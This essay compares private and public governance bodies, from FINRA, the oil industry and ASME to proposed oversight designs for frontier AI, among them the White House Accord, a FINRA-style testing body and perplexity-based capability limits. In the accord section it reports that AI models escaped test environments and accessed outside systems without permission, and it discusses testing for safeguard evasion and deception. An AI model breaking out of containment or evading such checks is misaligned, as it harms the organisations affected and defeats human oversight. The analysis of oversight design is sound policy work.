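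In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking back some of the work it gave to private bodies. It would run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks trades, which 29 exchanges and associations now manage. Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

### Challenges in court

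American courts are also considering how much power a private body like FINRA may have. In 2022 FINRA fined the broker Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine argued that Congress cannot let a private organisation put a firm out of business without enough government control.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. All three judges agreed on this point but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). FINRA changed its rules to require the review, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as AltsWire reports.

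In April 2026 a lower court dismissed most of Alpine's remaining claims. The court said it had no power to decide whether firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, and that Alpine would have to take that question directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)). Alpine said it would appeal. In another 2026 case, an appeals court ruled against a firm's owner who argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But the judges also raised doubts about penalties imposed without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

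Closer supervision by the SEC makes FINRA easier to defend against the constitutional objection that a private body is using government power unchecked. But it also makes FINRA look more like part of the government, which strengthens the argument that firms should have the same right to a jury as when the SEC itself seeks penalties. The Supreme Court upheld that right in SEC fraud cases in 2024. FINRA can still fine and expel firms, but anyone who copies its design for another industry would face the same unsettled questions.

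### Offshore oil and the American Petroleum Institute

A body that writes safety rules may have another job that conflicts with that work. The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the American oil industry's main trade association. It writes technical standards, many of which the government has adopted in its regulations, and it also lobbies against regulations that would cost its members money. It spent more than $4.8 million on federal lobbying in 2010, according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011).

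In 1991 the federal offshore regulator was planning a rule on safety management, but it agreed to a request from the American Petroleum Institute (API) to wait while the industry wrote its own standard. API published voluntary guidance in 1993, but the first edition did not cover drilling rigs. The government did not issue a compulsory rule until after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, according to Oil Change International, a campaign group citing the official investigation.

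On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling listed nine decisions that had increased the risk at the well. Seven of the decisions saved time, and all nine had safer alternatives. After the explosion, the government halted deepwater drilling across the Gulf, so companies that had nothing to do with the accident also lost money. Like the ten firms in the earlier example, these companies shared an interest in safety, but they had no private body that could act on it.

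The commission concluded that API's lobbying compromised its ability to set reliable safety standards. API replied that one accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. But according to Petroleum News, the commission found that the death rate on offshore rigs in recent years had been four times higher in American than in European waters. Many of the same companies worked in both, which suggests that local rules and habits mattered.

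The commission recommended a new private institute, partly modelled on INPO. API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, and it resembles the recommendation only in part:

| | What the commission recommended | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate from API and every other trade association | Part of API, with its own governing board |
| Audits | Assess both safety culture and actual practice | Accredits outside firms, which oil companies hire to audit their safety management |
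| Accountability | Chief executives compare safety records, and audit scores go to company boards and insurers | Shares lessons and publishes members' combined results without naming companies |
| Membership | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory if the institute proves effective | Voluntary |

Federal rules now require offshore operators to have a safety management system and regular audits, even if they do not join the center. This is an improvement on the voluntary guidance of 1993. But the center lacks a grade that a company's peers can see and an insurer that acts on that grade, which are the parts of INPO that put the most pressure on a weak company. Auditing management systems under Responsible Care also made no detectable difference to emissions or accidents.

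Copying INPO would have been difficult in any case. Oil companies compete with one another far more than the old electric utilities did, so they have more to hide from a rival's inspectors. According to Scientific American's *Safety First*, the commission also noted that oil companies might need an exemption from competition law.

### What competition law allows

Competition law exists partly to stop rival firms from acting together against customers or other firms, and a private governance body does something close to this when it punishes somebody. The Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress manufacturers, lost its case in the Supreme Court for this reason in 1941. The guild had boycotted shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and argued that the members were only protecting themselves. The Court ruled that even if copying was illegal, the manufacturers could not set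 up their own system to judge and punish it.

A safety purpose does not necessarily protect a private body from antitrust law either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheaper and more dangerous work. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

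These rulings still leave room for private standards, and American firms have gone on writing thousands of them. Competitors generally face less legal risk if they agree on a technical standard, publish who meets it and let each customer decide what to do. The risk is greater if they agree to refuse to deal with a firm or to limit what they sell.

Even a technical standard can be used against a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes one such case. The boiler code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, and McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a new design that included a short time delay.

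John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin to answer. He avoided showing his reply to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as unofficial. The reply implied that such a device was unsafe, although one mounted slightly higher on the boiler could still have cut off the fuel in time. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

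When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, ASME said that the code did not ban time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper reported the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared everyone involved. James's part in the original letter came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but sold its business for scrap value before the trial.

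ASME argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had acted to benefit their own companies. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and that ASME was in the best position to prevent the abuse. If ASME were liable only for actions it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing.

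The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2011) argues that members with conflicting interests can work together fairly if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests. These safeguards would have helped, but the subcommittee's balance did not matter once Hardin could answer the letter alone. A second person with no stake in the answer should also have checked it.

Large meetings can also fail to balance interests. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to attend a fire-safety association's annual meeting and vote against allowing plastic pipes. They won by 394 votes to 390. A jury found this unreasonable, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the main steel company could not escape liability by claiming it had only been trying to influence the law.

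Government supervision can give a private body more freedom. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. FINRA can therefore enforce rules against competing brokers in ways that would be legally risky for an ordinary trade association. In return, the brokers accept a government supervisor, and their customers have to rely on it to notice when a rule mainly protects the industry.

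The main types of private body compare as follows, with an example of each:

| | Entry | Funding | Output | Heaviest penalty | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary member body (INPO) | By choice, sometimes under pressure from insurers | Dues | Inspections, grades and warnings | Suspension or expulsion | Quick to warn, but a stubborn member can resist for years | A weak member ignores its peers until government acts |
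| Trade-association code (Responsible Care) | Often a condition of joining the association | Dues | Principles and management practices | Expulsion, which is rare | Often years to tighten a rule | Poor performers join and improve little |
| Certifier (UL) | A client applies | Clients' fees | Tests and certificates | Loss of the certificate | Often weeks or months per product | Leniency towards clients, or a test that misses the real danger |
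| Standards body (ASME) | Open to volunteers or national delegations | Document sales, dues and volunteers' time | Technical specifications | Usually none of its own | Often several years | Standards arrive late or favour the firms that wrote them |
| Supervised self-regulator (FINRA) | Compulsory for firms in the business | Compulsory fees | Binding rules, examinations and fines | Exclusion from the industry | Months for a new rule, years for a contested case | Both the body and its supervisor miss serious misconduct |

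## Bodies built and proposed for frontier AI

So far, frontier AI developers have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, and a set of promises to the White House under which each company hires its own auditor. More demanding designs have been proposed but not built. They are based on models from other industries: a supervised self-regulator like FINRA, government-licensed certifiers, or a public regulator like the one for aviation.

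| | Who is in | Who pays | Who inspects | What a defector loses | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American companies | Members | Nobody | At most its membership | Nothing formal |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, four of them also in the forum | Each company pays its own auditor | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Reputation and official goodwill | Sets dates and issues warnings |
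| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models reach set benchmarks | Mostly industry | The body itself, with federal agencies | Nothing at first, later the US market | Oversees the body |
| Ball's certifiers | Developers that opt in | Probably developers, through fees | Private bodies | Protection from some lawsuits | Licenses the certifiers |
| Aviation-style regulator | Everyone who wants to sell | Mostly taxpayers | Officials | Permission to sell | Runs the whole system |

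### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a proven commitment to safety, and will contribute to the forum's work, according to the forum's *Membership*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This threshold rises as the field advances but stays about a year behind the leaders. A developer six months behind the best American company would meet it, so the capability test does not exclude the stronger Chinese or European developers. The safety test might exclude them. It gives the forum some defence against adverse selection, but it also means that careless developers,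 whom the others have most reason to worry about, are likely to be outside the forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's most useful work is probably its exchange of warnings. Under an agreement from March 2025, members share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as particular attackers and their methods, and "capabilities of concern". The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples of such capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models acting autonomously. If one company finds a way past its safety filters, the others can test their own models before attackers try it on them.

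INPO does the same for nuclear plants, but its inspectors also check that each plant has acted on important warnings. The forum has no inspectors. Its members also compete, so they will probably tell each other about hackers more readily than about a dangerous new ability, which would reveal how far a company's research has got.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI. Several of the companies' models had recently escaped from tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without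 permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

The accord has four layers. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and make sure the company acts on them.

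The board committee may matter most. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone had apparently noticed the danger, so monitoring worked to that extent, but managers did not listen. A committee that hears such warnings directly could overrule managers, although directors can also side with them.

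Several layers of review protect a company only if they don't all depend on the same information. Suppose the internal team and the auditor each notice half of the serious faults. If they look independently, a quarter of the faults get past both. If the auditor sees only the evidence the internal team chose, and so finds nothing the team missed, half get past both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment and a possible government response. The accord states that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Leaders of the task force that oversees it told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October,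 and Trump has said that AI firms should police themselves, which gives companies that believe him little reason to fear a law.

The same meeting started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force is commissioning a report from the president's science advisers, and one of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers report hacks, breaches and other problems. That system could prove more important than the accord, because the government would regularly learn about failures that companies now disclose when and how they choose.

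In December the companies agreed on dates with the task force. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

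Oddly, companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. As Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline without being audited.

### Who may audit

The accord does not specify who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Customers would see only that both companies had passed. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and an independent check on the quality of audits.

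Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar complaint, adding that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both criticisms come from the audit trade: Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and the other article carries the name of A-LIGN, another audit firm. Established firms would gain from rules requiring accreditation they already have, much as guild masters gained from setting the examination. An AI researcher who knows how to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour might not qualify. Desai partly accepts this, as she thinks audits need technical evaluators as well as people trained in assurance.

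The auditors are right about the gap, whatever their motives. But their rules would still let the developer choose and pay the auditor, which is the larger problem. The six signatories could fairly easily copy the remedy from the Gujarat trial. They could each pay into a fund, let somebody else assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

### A FINRA for AI

Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that an executive order of June 2026 had already invited companies to give the American government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

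On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed giving this work to a permanent body modelled on FINRA. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a board that includes independent technical experts and people from open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

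The body would set benchmarks, and any model that reached certain scores on them would count as frontier. Its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. They would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that developers could not train models to pass them. Models below the threshold would be exempt, which protects universities and start-ups.

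Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis also says the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

In its voluntary stage, the body would ask for much the same access as the June order. A developer that submits its model may lose up to a month to a rival that doesn't, so competition does the most harm at this stage. Compulsory review would delay every developer equally. Hassabis thinks it could follow quickly, but he does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and making review compulsory would probably require an act of Congress.

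Google has published a similar plan for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it. According to Tech Policy Press, FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. The Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper, reports that FARO is modeled on FINRA, state bar associations and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid.

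The electric grid's reliability body moved from voluntary to compulsory rules only after the kind of blackout that the voluntary rules were meant to prevent. Utilities set it up in 1968, after a blackout in the north-east, and for 35 years they could break its rules without penalty. In August 2003, another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the rules. Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005, and enforcement began in 2007.

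Hassabis's plan got a friendly reception. Fortune (2026) reports that even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, saw merit in it. Bloomberg reported within days that the White House was reviewing its own version, which the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee. The commission has experience supervising a self-regulator but no particular experience testing AI models. Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). The accord the White House obtained in September did not create such a body.

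### Certifiers that protect developers from lawsuits

Under Dean Ball's 2025 framework, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Joining would be voluntary, but as an incentive, a certified developer could not be sued when a customer misused its model and hurt somebody. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the certifier withdrew the certificate. The commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

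Suppose a developer expects to pay 50 a year in claims over misuse, and a precaution costing 10 would cut those claims to 30. The developer will take the precaution without a regulator, because it spends 10 to save 20. Once a certificate protects it from the claims, the precaution saves it nothing, so it will take the precaution only if the certifier requires it. The certifier therefore replaces the courts as well as adding to them, and the public is worse off if the certifier requires less precaution than the threat of lawsuits would have produced.

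Developers would choose among competing certifiers, as banks chose among credit rating agencies. Ball's remedy is to threaten the certifier's own licence. That threat may be hard to carry out against a certifier with several large clients, because they would all suddenly need another one. Google faced the same difficulty when it removed Symantec's web certificates. The threat would be more credible if clients had a fixed period to switch certifiers without losing their protection.

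California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill along these lines, SB 813, in February 2025. As introduced, it would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", whose certificates would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate that year. SB 53, the disclosure law California passed in 2025, doesn't offer developers this protection. Lawmakers may have found it easier to require disclosure than to take away the right to sue in return for certificates from bodies that did not yet exist.

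### An aviation-style regulator

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the White House Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". He would prefer a public regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency can keep an airliner from carrying passengers until it approves the design, and it can ground every aircraft of a type at once, in both cases without the manufacturer's consent.

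A public regulator would solve the problem that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, because rivals would face the same limits. It also wouldn't depend on members who can resign, and it could apply the same rules to foreign companies that want to sell in the country. It would avoid the awkward voluntary stage and the dependence on industry money in Hassabis's proposal.

Aviation also shows that a public agency can struggle to hire enough experts and to act quickly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not have enough specialists to check everything itself, so it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would have at least as much trouble hiring, since AI companies pay far more than governments. Speed would also be a problem,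 because the FAA can take five to nine years to certify a new aircraft. An AI regulator could have the same legal power to stop a product, but it would need to decide much faster when to use it.

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

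A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts pieces of words.) If it gave the *n* words that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that an outsider with access to the model could easily check on a text the developer had never seen.

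Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback on the results.

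His objections seem strong. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4, and a developer could then train one of them on hacking tasks until it was far better at hacking, with no fall in perplexity. A limit on perplexity would not stop that and might encourage it. A better limit would probably combine several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities, though this would lead to more arguments about what counts.

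The exchange still made progress, because a shared measure would help rivals see whether the others were holding back. Outsiders could use it to check released models, but a developer might train a stronger one and keep it for its own use. Competition law is also an obstacle unless a government agency supervises the limits, so OpenAI's idea may need a body like the one Hassabis proposed.

### Five design questions

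*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen (former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency), Tabassi and Duffy, argues that the choice of institution matters less than the details. It poses five questions for a FINRA-style body: whether the body is independent, how it handles national security, who will accept it as legitimate, whether it has access and talent, and whether anyone can measure what it is supposed to judge.

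A governance body with few members is harder to keep independent of them. FINRA has thousands of member firms, but a frontier AI body might have six, and if they paid equally, losing one would cost it 17% of its income. The usual safeguard is a public majority on the board, which FINRA has but is now trying to give up. Nguyen and colleagues want to spend industry money on shared testing equipment and keep it away from anyone who defines "safe" or "tested". Established institutions such as RAND would do the testing. This separates industry money from judgments about safety more cleanly than Hassabis's or Google's proposal, but it needs a large source of neutral funding, which Nguyen and colleagues do not name. The White House Accord offers the least independence because each company pays whoever evaluates it.

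FINRA offers no guidance on national security, because examining stockbrokers doesn't produce information useful to a foreign army. A report explaining how to get an AI model to design a pathogen would be dangerous in itself, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing ratings, giving findings to the developer in confidence, and restricting secret details to officials with security clearance. They recommend fixing the boundaries between these categories in advance so that secrecy doesn't spread.

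They also warn that the body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies. The government's own arrangements already carry that risk, because the director of national intelligence chairs the task force on the accord. Officials in that position may be slow to publish a weakness that their own agencies could use.

Legitimacy depends partly on which harms the body considers. Google's plan separates frontier risks from issues such as privacy and consumer protection, which it would leave to other rules. Tech Policy Press objects that Google is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". The organisers of Asilomar faced the same complaint but had a better defence than Google, because they were delaying their own experiments at the time.

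Allied governments may not want an industry-funded American body to set the world's standards. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for these governments and for public interest groups. In June 2026, AI executives proposed a common standards framework to G7 leaders. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the proposal if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. The Accord has seats only for the companies and the administration.

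Outside evaluators' access to frontier models now depends on each company's goodwill. They usually get access for one release at a time, after signing a confidentiality agreement. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether even Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements covering both access and funding, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report.

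They would also include models that a company uses internally and has not released. This improves on Hassabis's proposal, which puts the review at most 30 days before release. The models that broke out of test environments caused damage during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent it. Every design also faces a shortage of experts. A body that borrows them from developers gains skill at the expense of its independence, and one that bars its staff from later taking jobs with developers will have to pay them more.

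Measurement may be the hardest of the five. If testers try 100 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, a million similar attempts after release would produce 30,000 successes. Testers would need about three million failures in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in a million, and even then they would have tested only the tricks they thought of.

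Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, and acknowledging that early results are provisional. The disappointing results of Responsible Care's audits suggest that certifying processes also carries risks. An AI body would do better to test how often a developer's safeguards fail against attacks the developer did not choose.

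### How AI differs from nuclear power

AI has a small number of well-known firms, one of the conditions that helped INPO. But those firms compete for customers, whereas most utilities did not when INPO began. An Anthropic researcher who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn valuable trade secrets. Inspection by competitors' employees therefore seems unworkable, so an AI body would have to employ full-time inspectors or hire people who have left the industry.

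Competition also weakens the shared interest in safety that Trout sees among AI developers, because a company that stops to fix a problem can lose customers permanently. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers could not switch to another supplier.

A reactor changes little over decades, so an inspection is still informative two years later, when the next one is due. But AI developers revise their models constantly. If six companies each submitted a new version every month, a standards body would have to complete 72 reviews a year, and each model might be out of date soon after its review ended. The body could review only large changes, but it would then need a rule for what counts as large, and a small change in training can remove a safeguard.

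Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run and alter a copy. No regulator can shut down such a model the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, because nobody knows where all the copies are. Hassabis would have developers work with his standards body on serious flaws found after release. That works for a model on a company's own servers but not for downloaded copies. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models, and it should cover what they can do after someone removes their safeguards.

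INPO could include every American operator because reactors need a federal licence and cannot move abroad. The developers in the Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord are all American, and competitors in China and Europe have joined neither. Hassabis proposes applying the same tests to all frontier models, foreign or American, before their deployment in the United States. This would give foreign companies that wanted American customers a reason to submit their models, and it could stop American cloud companies from hosting models that failed. The tests would not cover foreign developers that sold only at home, or people who downloaded the weights.
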